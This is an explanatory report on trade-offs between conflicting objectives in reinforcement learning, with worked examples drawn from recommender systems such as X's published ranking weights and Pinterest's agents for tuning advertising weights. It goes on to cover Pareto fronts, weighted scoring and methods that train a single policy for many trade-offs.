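# Trade-offs between conflicting objectives in reinforcement learning agents, with revenue and content quality in recommender systems as the main case

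## How an agent comes to have conflicting objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Engineers use it to control robots and vehicles, to train chat assistants and to decide what people see in online feeds. In the textbook case, the program has one goal, such as winning a game, and a single number measures how well it is doing. Most practical uses have several goals. The company behind a feed wants both advertising revenue and content worth seeing, but past some point more of one means less of the other, so someone has to decide how much of each to accept.

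Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees, are a good place to study conflicting objectives because their operators test changes on live users and publish many of the results. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) collects 228 such papers from 2020 to 2024, excluding advertising.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes a state, the information it has about the situation, and takes an action. A new state follows, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. In a feed, the state might include a person's recent viewing and the time of day. The action is the choice of what to show next, and the reward might be 1 if the person watches to the end and 0 otherwise.

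A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects over time, with later rewards usually counted for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. People and machines do not respond the same way every time, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many runs. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process.

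When the reward is a single number (a scalar reward), any two policies can be compared by their returns, and either one is higher or they tie. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the case with several objectives, called a multi-objective Markov decision process. The reward there is a vector, a list with one number for each objective, so the return is also a list. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the discount factor are the same as in the single-objective case.

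Suppose an agent fills three slots in a feed with one advertisement and two good videos. Each reward is a vector of revenue and quality. The advertisement yields (1, 0) and each video yields (0, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9 and the advertisement in first place, the return is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.81 × (0, 1) = (1, 1.71). With the advertisement in last place, it is (0.81, 1.9). Placing the advertisement first therefore gives more revenue but less quality, and the returns alone do not determine which order is better.

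### The Pareto front

One policy is still clearly better than another, or Pareto-dominates it, if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes of policies that no other policy dominates. From any outcome on the front, improving one objective means worsening another.

Take a feed with two objectives, revenue *r* and content quality *q*, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that the best results within reach lie on the curve

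*q* = 10 − *r*²/10.

A feed with no advertising earns nothing and has a quality of 10, while a feed that maximizes revenue earns 10 and has a quality of 0. Other policies fall between these extremes, such as (5, 7.5) and (2, 9.6), with revenue written first. The policy at (5, 7.5) earns 3 units more, and the policy at (2, 9.6) has 2.1 units more quality, so neither dominates the other. A policy at (4, 7) is worse than the one at (5, 7.5) on both measures, so nobody who cares about revenue and quality has a reason to keep it.

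The quality lost per unit of revenue also grows as *r* increases. Raising *r* from 2 to 3 lowers quality by 0.5 units, raising it from 5 to 6 lowers quality by 1.1, and raising it from 9 to 10 lowers quality by 1.9. A company that already has a lot of advertising therefore gives up much more quality for the same gain in revenue than a company that has little.

Picking one point on the front requires a utility function, a rule that scores each combination of outcomes by its value to the decision-maker. Hayes and colleagues assume only that utility does not fall when one objective improves and none gets worse. That is enough to reject (4, 7) in favour of (5, 7.5), but not to choose between (5, 7.5) and (2, 9.6), which depends on what the decision-maker wants. If the utility function is known, it ranks all policies and the problem becomes an ordinary single-objective one again, but Hayes and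 colleagues note that this is not always possible or desirable. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for working with the whole front where safety, fairness and efficiency compete, because a single number hides how much of each a policy gives up.

### Where the conflict comes from

In physical systems, objectives often conflict because of how the system works. Running a wind turbine to produce more power puts more stress on its parts, so it wears out sooner. A reservoir operator has to store water in winter and spring for farmers to use later, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood its shores. Hayes and colleagues give both examples. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) studies heavy trucks, where safety is traded against travel time and energy use.

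In recommender systems, much of the conflict comes from people who want different things. As Jannach describes in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a hotel-booking site serves guests, hotel owners and itself. A guest may want a cheap room near the centre. Owners, who pay the site a commission on each booking, want as many suitable guests as possible to see their hotels. The site can earn more by recommending slightly more expensive rooms, but it also has to give every hotel some exposure, because owners who get no bookings may leave.

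Creators on social media are in much the same position as the hotel owners. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report on code that the social network X released in August 2026, describes a mechanism that helps little-known authors. Its settings apply to posts less than a day old from accounts with up to 1,000 followers and target roughly the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The post that would otherwise have held that place moves down, so giving the newcomer a chance makes the feed slightly worse for the reader.

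Advertisers add another interest. On Pinterest, an image-sharing site, an advertiser bids an amount for each click or purchase, and the site estimates its revenue from an advertisement by multiplying the bid by the probability of that action. A $2 bid with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents, the same as a 50-cent bid with a 4% chance, although four times as many people would click on the second advertisement. Because the revenue estimate does not reflect this difference, the site adds an estimate of value to the user, based on the chances that the person will click, stay on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds, or buy (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*).

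Revenue and the user's interest also overlap. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. The user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends about 1.8 hours on the app. The platform earns money when people see and click on advertisements between the videos, so its revenue depends on users opening the feed and staying there. Its central business metric is therefore engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicks, saves, replies and viewing time. Revenue and the user's interest conflict when an advertisement takes the place of something better, or when the videos that hold attention longest are not the ones people are glad to have watched.

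Even a shop that cares only about sales has conflicting measures of success. Zou and Sun point out that an attractive product may get clicks but few purchases if its price is too high. Cheap products sell, but a page full of them keeps the total value of sales low.

Short-term and long-term objectives can also conflict. Headlines that promise more than the article delivers bring a news site many clicks at first, but disappointed readers may later trust its recommendations less. Discounted hotel rooms increase bookings but can hurt profit. Jannach observes that most academic studies test a recommender once, on a fixed set of data, and so cannot detect these delayed effects.

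Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, including reward functions that are multi-objective or poorly specified. They wrote that a system's owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise. The owners train an agent to improve one metric and then discover others that they also need to protect. The researchers advised reporting each part of the reward separately, so that the people concerned could see which compromises a policy was making. At the time they knew of no method for finding Pareto-optimal solutions that had scaled to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

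An agent's objectives do not always conflict. Jannach cites work on music playlists in which making the songs fit together better also made predictions of what people would play more accurate. Whether two objectives compete in a given system needs to be measured.

### How a recommender system works

A large platform may have millions of items and only a fraction of a second in which to choose among them. A slow, careful model cannot examine them all, so most systems work in stages. The description that X (2026) published with an earlier version of its code, in May, shows a typical sequence:

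1. The system gathers what it knows about the user, such as recent activity and the accounts the user follows.
2. It finds candidates. Some are recent posts from those accounts, and others come from a search across the whole network for posts that resemble the user's interests.
3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
4. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the probability of 15 user actions. Most are welcome, such as a like, a reply or a share. Four are not: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
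5. A formula merges the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which the system orders the posts, and the highest-scoring ones go into the feed after a final check for deleted, violent or spam content.

Pinterest's home feed has the same basic design. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) report in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that each time a user asks for content, the system retrieves about 2,000 candidates, predicts several actions for each and merges the predictions. Both systems merge predictions by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. Those weights largely determine the trade-off between objectives, but later adjustments also affect it. X lowers the score of a post when the same author already appears in the feed, and Antipov reports a further step that rearranges posts so that neighbours are less alike,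 which sacrifices some ranking score.

Reinforcement learning can be used at different points in this process. The most direct use is to have the agent choose the items, so that its action is the post or video to show and its reward is the user's response. This closely matches the textbook setup, but the possible actions number in the millions or even billions, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues noted in 2020, which makes learning hard.

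In a smaller task, the agent chooses only the weights and leaves the predictions unchanged. *GRADE* (2025) takes this approach and uses user feedback, such as clicks and purchases, as the reward. *xMTF* (2025) follows a whole session, from when the user opens the app until they leave. At each request, the system scores a new set of candidates, shows the best ones and collects feedback. The agent can therefore learn that its current choice affects whether the user makes another request.

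Pinterest has built one agent to choose weights for its advertisements and another for its home feed. For advertisements, Yang and colleagues add estimated revenue and estimated user value into one scalar reward. The agent tunes the weights, but staff still decide how much each kind of user action counts in that sum. For the home feed, Zhou and colleagues use a reward vector with two entries. The first is 1 if the person saves at least one post, and the second is 1 if the person sees at least one post among related posts. The agent picks from 49 combinations of two weights, with seven values for each, and predicts the two rewards separately, so staff can change the balance between them without retraining the agent. This is a Pareto method that uses a neural network on live traffic, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues could not find in 2019. Both Pinterest agents consider only the current request,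 so neither learns how its choice affects the user's later visits.

Reinforcement learning can also train the recommender itself. The Chinese video company Kuaishou did this with OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations directly. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test on 5% of traffic in two feeds with 400 million daily users. In that test, OneRec alone matched the company's existing multi-part system. A second version, which used a separate model to select among OneRec's suggestions, increased time spent in the app by 0.54% in one feed and 1.24% in the other.

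A single model can still have several objectives. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds three parts to the design, one each for watch time, shares and new items, and gives each an explicit quota. Setting these quotas means deciding how much each objective should count. The developers tested the design for seven days on the short-video service Kwai in Brazil, using an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Usage time per device rose by 0.37%, and the measure for new items rose by 2.09%.

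### Four views and four questions

People who build and study these systems disagree about who should make that decision and how. Companies commonly combine the objectives into one weighted score and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Many researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning would keep the objectives separate, work out which trade-offs are possible and let someone choose among them afterwards. Others prefer limits and priorities, such as a minimum quality that the system must meet regardless of revenue. A fourth group wants people outside the system, such as users, affected groups or lawmakers, to decide.

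Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact and theory. Can a single number express every trade-off a reasonable person might want? Do the same weights suit different systems, or does each feed, vehicle or chat assistant need its own? Do revenue and quality still conflict over months and years, when users who dislike a feed have had time to leave? Do measures of quality, usually engagement, match what people value?

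## Combining the objectives into one weighted score

The most common way to settle a trade-off is to multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a company wants its feed to get both clicks and long views, and must choose which of two posts to show first. For one user, its models predict that post A has a 0.10 probability of a click and a 0.02 probability of a long view. For post B, both probabilities are 0.05. With a weight of 1 on each objective, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A goes first. If the company keeps the weight on clicks at 1 and raises the weight on long views above about 1.67, B goes first. At a weight of 5, for example, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 and B scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.30.

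Only the ratio between the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the order of the items unchanged. The ratio sets how much of one objective the company will give up for the other. If long views have five times the weight of clicks, the company will give up to five percentage points of click probability to gain one point of long-view probability.

Researchers call this method linear scalarisation because it turns a list of numbers into a single number, or scalar. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe scalarisation as by far the most common approach in practice and cite public accounts of Facebook's and TikTok's feeds as examples.

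### Why companies use it

A weighted sum lets engineers use ordinary learning algorithms unaltered because it combines the objectives into a single reward. In the feed with one advertisement and two good videos, placing the advertisement first returned (1, 1.71) in revenue and quality, and placing it last returned (0.81, 1.9). With a weight of 2 on revenue and 1 on quality, the totals are 3.71 and 3.52. An agent that receives a reward of 2 for the advertisement and 1 for each video gets the same totals, because weighting the rewards before adding them up over time gives the same result as weighting them afterwards.

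With positive weights, the method also never selects a wasteful policy. For example, the outcome (4, 7) lies below the curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10 and cannot win, because (5, 7.5) is better on both objectives. If quality has a weight of 1 and revenue a weight of *w*, the highest score on that curve is at *r* = 5*w*. A revenue weight of 0.4 therefore selects (2, 9.6), and a weight of 1 selects (5, 7.5). Staff can reach every point on the curve by changing *w* alone. This works because the curve bulges outward. The method is harder to use on a front that curves inward in places.

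People can also read the weights and argue about them. Yang and colleagues, who set out to replace manual tuning at Pinterest, call it clear and interpretable and say it remains very popular in industry. Staff can change a weight without retraining the prediction models, which helps when priorities shift quickly, as they do around Black Friday. Twitter changed its weights so often that it kept them in a file separate from the rest of its code, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

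### X's ranking formula

That analysis followed Twitter's release of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The formula was already a weighted sum of predicted user actions. Narayanan considered it the most important part of the release and noted that no major social media platform had published such a formula before.

The 2023 weights strongly favoured conversation. Social Media Today lists 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, 13.5 for any reply and 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes. A repost was weighted 1, a like 0.5 and watching half of a video 0.005, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, gives −369 for a report and −74 for milder negative feedback, including muting or blocking the author.

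The company, now X, rebuilt the system and began publishing it again in 2026. On 10 January its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements, and to update it every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) reported that the 20 January release described the weighted sum but left out the numerical weights, the ranking of advertisements and the training data.

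A second release, on 15 May, added a pipeline that outsiders could run and a module that places advertisements among posts. By then X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, a claim that helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm* presented as the main news. One large neural network made the predictions, but X still combined them in a sum with hand-set weights. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed this sum was gone, then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions.

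X released the weights on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, confirmed that the new codebase included them and put it at roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. The table compares some of these weights with those from 2023, when a single weight of −74 covered the three milder kinds of negative feedback.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
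|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In Social Media Today's list for August, copying a post's link to share it elsewhere has the largest positive weight, 20. Sending a post by direct message has a weight of 5, and following the author has a weight of 4.

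These weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many readers at first divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are also more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. A large weight may only compensate for a rare action, so judging how much an objective matters requires the typical probabilities as well as the weights.

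*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, shows that the adjustments X makes after the sum can be large. X multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. If two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. The increase raises a post's score only where the model predicts a reply, so it favours conversation between friends over friends' posts in general.

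The August release still left out important things, including the advertising auction and the trained parameters of the live model (*What's missing*, 2026). Outsiders can see how X weighs a reply against a mute, but without the auction they cannot see how it weighs revenue against the quality of the feed. They also cannot confirm that the published weights are the ones in use, as several commenters on Slashdot complained.

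The missing model parameters also make the system harder to inspect. After the January release, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new system was less transparent than it looked, because preferences once written in the code are now contained in the trained model. If the model has learned that angry posts attract replies, it will predict many replies for them, and a seemingly harmless weight on replies will push them up the feed. Publishing the weights in August did not answer this objection, because the weights don't show how the model arrives at the predictions they multiply.

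### Who sets the weights

Senior staff often choose the weights by judgement. At Pinterest, according to Yang and colleagues, a leadership team drawn from several departments traditionally set them for advertising. Senior staff also decide what to count. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. In X's August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

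X has continued to adjust its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December, Mick, a user who reads every release, traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are increases of exactly 10%, so they look more like manual adjustments than the output of an optimisation program. The weight on a like has meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" therefore offsets 78.7 likes, down from 86.4 in August, even though its own weight has become more negative.

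Changes of this size can reorder a feed. A quiet post might have a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested", while a heated post has chances of 6%, 4% and 0.4%. If only these three actions count, the quiet post scores 0.0568 under the August weights and the heated post scores 0.0572, so the heated post ranks just above the quiet one. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", and the reply weight still at 5, the quiet post scores 0.0651 and the heated post 0.0196.

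A platform can add an objective to the formula without any immediate effect by giving it a weight of zero. Mick found that X had done this with a prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video, and X can raise the weight at any time. Mick also says that publishing the weights has a weakness, because people write posts to suit them. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label, although Mick could not confirm that this rule was already active.

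Companies often check changes to the weights with A/B tests. Jeunen and colleagues, who worked at the Indian social media company ShareChat, describe how one short-video platform chose its weights. Analysts first searched past data for the weights whose scores best tracked retention (whether users come back). Staff then adjusted the weights by hand over several rounds, testing each change on live users and keeping the weights that did best. The researchers call this method effective because it measures the real outcome directly, but slow and costly because there are far more possible combinations than anyone can test.

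Yang and colleagues also criticise manual tuning because staff often do not write down precisely what they are trying to maximise, so nobody can say whether a new set of weights is better. They add that the resulting weights are the same for every user and season.

### Learning the weights from data

Both teams responded by having a program choose the weights. Jeunen and colleagues treat a set of weights as an action and a single long-term goal, such as retention or growth, as the reward. They call it the North Star. Their platform's formula combined nine predictions, including predicted likes, shares and views. For three weeks, the team randomly varied the weights for 4.5 million users and recorded what those users did.

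The team could then estimate how new weights would perform without testing them on users. The method averages the recorded outcomes but counts a user more heavily if that user's random weights were close to the new ones. When few users are close, the estimate rests on little data and can be far too high by chance. The program therefore maximises the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. In simulations with small samples, the standard formula gave intervals that were too narrow. The team's correction cut the amount of data needed for a reliable interval by a factor of up to 60.

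Retention was too noisy to learn from directly. The confidence intervals for the new weights extended to a 300% increase in retention, which no change to a recommender could produce. The team instead used a less noisy reward, which it had built from past A/B tests to move with the North Star.

Two live tests followed, each lasting 14 days. On the first platform, with 6.4 million users in the test, the learned weights raised this substitute reward by between 0.04% and 0.27% and the number of heavy users by between 0.07% and 0.30%. Neither retention nor time on the platform changed measurably. On a second platform, with 10 million users and separate weights for each feed, retention rose by between 0.01% and 0.25% and time by between 0.08% and 1.14%. These gains are small but valuable at this scale, and the first platform's existing weights had already been through several rounds of tuning.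 The first test also shows the risk of using a substitute reward, which can improve without a measurable change in retention.

### Pinterest's advertising system

Pinterest's agent goes further and picks a new set of weights for every request, depending on who is asking and when. The formula that ranks the advertisements adds the estimated value to the user to the estimated revenue *R*, provided that the revenue is high enough:

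score = *R* + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, if *R* is at least *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Here each *p* is the probability of an action such as a click, a click that lasts more than 30 seconds or a purchase, and each *w* is its weight. The number *b* is the reserve price, the least revenue for which Pinterest will show an advertisement. The $2 bid with a 1% chance of a click and the 50-cent bid with a 4% chance each have an expected revenue of 2 cents. If a click has a weight of 10 cents, their scores are 2.1 and 2.4 cents, so the advertisement that users are more likely to click on wins. If the reserve price is 2.5 cents, both score zero, however much users might like them. The reserve price is therefore a fixed limit in a method that otherwise lets a gain in one objective make up for a loss in another.

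The formula can easily contain ten or more adjustable numbers. If each of ten numbers had ten possible values, the agent would have to choose among ten billion combinations, far too many to learn about from the available data. The team therefore put related numbers into three groups, so that each group changes as a unit. For example, the weights on clicks and long clicks rise and fall together. With ten levels per group, the agent has 1,000 possible actions.

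The state consists of the user's profile (such as age and city), the user's past clicks and purchases, and the time and country of the request. A neural network turns the state into a probability for each of the 1,000 actions, and the system uses the most probable one.

To gather training data, the team let the system pick an action completely at random on at most 0.5% of requests. It then trained the network with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly without first estimating how good each situation is. In each round, the network's parameters *θ* change as follows:

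*θ* ← *θ* + *η* × average of [ *reward* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) ].

In this expression, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*, ∇ is the direction of change in *θ* that raises this probability fastest, and *η* is the step size. The average covers a batch of recorded requests. Each update makes the recorded actions more probable, in proportion to their rewards. Random exploration tries all 1,000 actions about equally often, so those with higher rewards become more probable than the others. The discount factor is zero because the agent considers only the current request.

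Five of the six configurations the Pinterest team reports failed, including every one that used finer-grained actions or an actor-critic method, which estimates the value of each situation. Exploring close to the existing weights also worked poorly, because the agent saw too few examples of anything different. Jeunen and colleagues, however, recommend staying close to the existing weights and warn against uniform randomisation. The number of weights probably explains much of the disagreement. If engineers draw eight weights uniformly, all eight fall within the middle 80% of their ranges only about one time in six, so most of the data comes from unusual combinations. Pinterest had only three groups of ten levels, so it could try every option.

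### The A/B tests and the choice of reward

Both parts of the reward, estimated revenue and estimated user value, come from bids and predicted probabilities rather than actual clicks, so any error in the predictions carries over into what the agent learns. User value is a weighted sum, with one weight each for clicks, long clicks and purchases. The team set these weights to 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for advertisers who pay per click, to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for those who pay per purchase or sign-up, and all to zero for those who pay each time an advertisement appears.

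Compared with hand-set weights, this mixed reward raised clicks as a share of advertisements shown by 9.71% in the segment where the agent was active. Long clicks rose by 7.73% and conversions (actions such as purchases) by 1.26%. Revenue fell by 0.16%, which was not statistically significant. Across the whole platform, revenue rose by 0.27% and clicks by 1.62%. Pinterest considers even a 0.5% rise in clicks substantial.

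The team then repeated the experiment with other rewards. One counted only revenue, and another added the same bonus for clicks and long clicks to every kind of campaign. The table shows the changes in the treated segment.

| Reward | Revenue | Clicks | Long clicks | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with weights for each campaign type | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
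| Revenue plus a shared click bonus | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

In these figures, moving from the shared bonus to the mixed reward gained 1.13 percentage points of revenue and lost 3.7 points of long clicks, or about 3 points of long clicks for each point of revenue. Moving from the mixed reward to revenue alone gained another 0.39 points of revenue and lost 11.5 points of long clicks, or about 30 for each point of revenue. Each further point of revenue meant losing more long clicks, as on the curve in the earlier example. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the revenue differences are small and the rewards ran in separate experiments, but a tenfold difference suggests that the last fraction of a percent of revenue was not worth the lost long clicks.

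The shared click bonus caused particular trouble for impression campaigns, in which advertisers pay for each appearance whether or not anyone clicks. Clicks on these campaigns rose by 15.87%, but revenue fell by 1.43% and the number of appearances by 2.41%. The team removed the user-value part of the reward for impression campaigns and scaled up the revenue part to keep their total reward about as large as that of other campaigns. Revenue then rose by 0.21% and appearances by 0.33%, but most of the benefit to users disappeared, with the gain in clicks shrinking to 0.97% and long clicks falling by 1.17%.

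A similar adjustment helped campaigns that pay for conversions. When the team made conversions the only user action in their reward, the change in the conversion rate went from −1.09% to +0.28%, but the revenue gain shrank from 1.20% to 0.17%.

The agent learned to adjust the weights and reserve price to users' behavior, more finely than a leadership team could realistically do by hand. For users who often click on advertisements, it raised the weight on clicks and lowered both the weight on conversions and the reserve price. For users who often buy, it tended to set a higher reserve price. Yang and colleagues suggest that it can do so because advertisers will pay more to reach likely buyers.

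However, staff still decided the trade-off, now by setting the weights in the reward instead of those in the ranking formula. The same learning method raised long clicks by 11.4% with one reward and lowered them by 3.81% with another. Jeunen and colleagues' system likewise requires someone to choose the North Star metric.

Moving the decision up requires the staff to write down what they want, and they choose a handful of numbers instead of a separate set for each user and season. But they lose some of the weighted sum's advantages. A neural network now sets the weights in the ranking formula, and they change with every request, so nobody can read them off a list, and the team was still building tools to monitor them. When priorities change, the team also has to retrain the agent with a new reward. Pinterest's home-feed system avoids this retraining by predicting its two rewards separately.

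## Keeping the objectives separate and choosing later

Many researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning would train for a range of trade-offs at the start and let someone choose among the results, rather than retrain an agent each time priorities change.

Hayes and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach. Engineers who adjust a reward by trial and error stop at the first acceptable policy, so they may never see a much better one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. One team trained a controller on a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. A later team compared policies from several utility functions and found some that performed better than the original controller.

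Engineers also have to guess how a weight will affect the outcome. Doubling the weight on electricity output does not generally double a power plant's output. When engineers choose the weights, they make assumptions about the preferences of others, such as the government that owns a reservoir. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this puts the power to decide "where it does not belong".

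Separate objectives also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it learned from a single number, its owner can find out only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. With separate estimates, the owner can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

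Hayes and colleagues add that people change their minds and that a single additive reward cannot express some preferences. Other researchers dispute the second claim.

### When several policies are worth learning

Learning several policies makes sense when nobody knows the right weights yet. Wind farm operators can't say how much power to give up to protect the turbines, because the link between stress on the parts and later repair costs is poorly understood. They can compute a set of policies now and pick one when they know more.

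Keeping the objectives separate also helps when a person or group has to choose among several outcomes. Farmers, shore residents and power companies want different things from a reservoir, and a council can choose more easily when it can see which outcomes are achievable. Seeing the outcomes can also reveal a missing objective. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a city trains an agent to control traffic and treats pollution as one total. A map then shows high pollution around a school, so the city splits the pollution objective in two.

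In other cases the weights are known but will change. Military equipment can take more than ten years to build, and each new government may have different priorities. An agent that relearns after every change performs badly until it has adapted, whereas an agent with a ready-made set of policies can switch immediately.

A single policy is enough when the decision-maker's utility function is known and stable. For example, a firm that trades goods at fixed prices can add up their value. A single policy can also be enough if the agent asks the user about their preferences during training and optimizes for them.

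### Coverage sets

Suppose a company has four policies for its feed, with these outcomes in revenue and quality: A (2, 9.6), B (5, 7.5), C (8, 3.6) and D (6.5, 5.4). None of them dominates another, so all four are on the Pareto front. If quality has a weight of 1 and revenue a weight of *w*, A has the highest weighted sum when *w* is below 0.7, B when it is between 0.7 and 1.3, C when it is above 1.3, and D at no value of *w*.

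A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function the decision-maker might have. If that function is certain to be a weighted sum, A, B and C are enough, and they form a convex coverage set. If the company might instead want the highest-quality policy that earns at least 6, it also needs D.

Random mixing can make D unnecessary again. If the company uses B for half of all sessions and C for the other half, the average outcome is (6.5, 5.55), which matches D on revenue and beats it on quality. Hayes and colleagues report that, more generally, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for any utility function that rises with each objective, provided that mixing is acceptable and only averages matter. But mixing is not always acceptable. For example, patients would object to a doctor choosing their medicine at random.

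### How to train for many trade-offs

The simplest method is to choose a grid of weights, run ordinary training once for each weight and discard the duplicate policies. In the example above, a grid with steps of 0.1 would produce policy A seven times, once for each weight from 0 to 0.6.

An adaptive search avoids much of this waste. It first trains at the two extremes, which gives A and C. These two tie at *w* = 1, so the next run uses that weight and finds B. The new ties are at 0.7 and 1.3. Runs at those weights find nothing better, so the search ends after five runs. The resulting convex coverage set is complete if each run found the best policy for its weight. Engineers can save more time by starting each run from what earlier runs learned.

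Another method trains a single neural network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which applies this method to humanoid robots, writes such a policy as *π*(*a* | *s*, *w*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* under weights *w*. During training, the program usually draws new random weights for each episode (one run of the task) and uses them to score the agent's actions. The network learns a wide range of trade-offs this way, so a user can change the weights without retraining it. The heavy-truck study, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, combines this method with adaptive search. About half of its training uses the weights expected to bring the largest improvement, and the rest uses random ones.

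Both methods can use value estimates that keep one number per objective. The network might estimate that an action will bring 3 units of revenue and 5 of quality, rather than a single value of 8, and the agent applies the weights only when it chooses an action. In a task with many steps, even these separate numbers depend on the weights, because the weights affect what the agent does next. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) therefore feeds the weights into the part of its network that estimates returns, although the returns themselves are unweighted. An agent that considers only the current step can use the same estimates for every trade-off.

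Methods that keep the objectives separate usually still assume a weighted sum for the final choice. Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023), in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, list eight entries for methods that learn several policies, and six of them make this assumption. Less is known about other utility functions. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that with these functions it is unclear whether each setting has a unique solution, or whether a small change in the setting leads to only a small change in the solution.

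### Checking that the weights work

A network can take weights as an input and still respond to them badly. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested this on three games by running each trained agent with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. For each objective, they compared the ranking of the runs by weight with the ranking by return. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brought a higher return on that objective, and a negative correlation means that it tended to bring a lower one.

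In Tetris the agent responded well to the weights, with correlations between weight and result of 0.87 for combos, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. When the researchers changed the weights halfway through a game to favour rotation alone, the agent soon rotated pieces much more often. In Snake the correlation was 0.96 for the objective concerning death but −0.16 for food and −0.66 for an objective called "corpse", so raising the "corpse" weight tended to lower the result. In a battle-arena game, the weight on towers had almost no effect (0.06).

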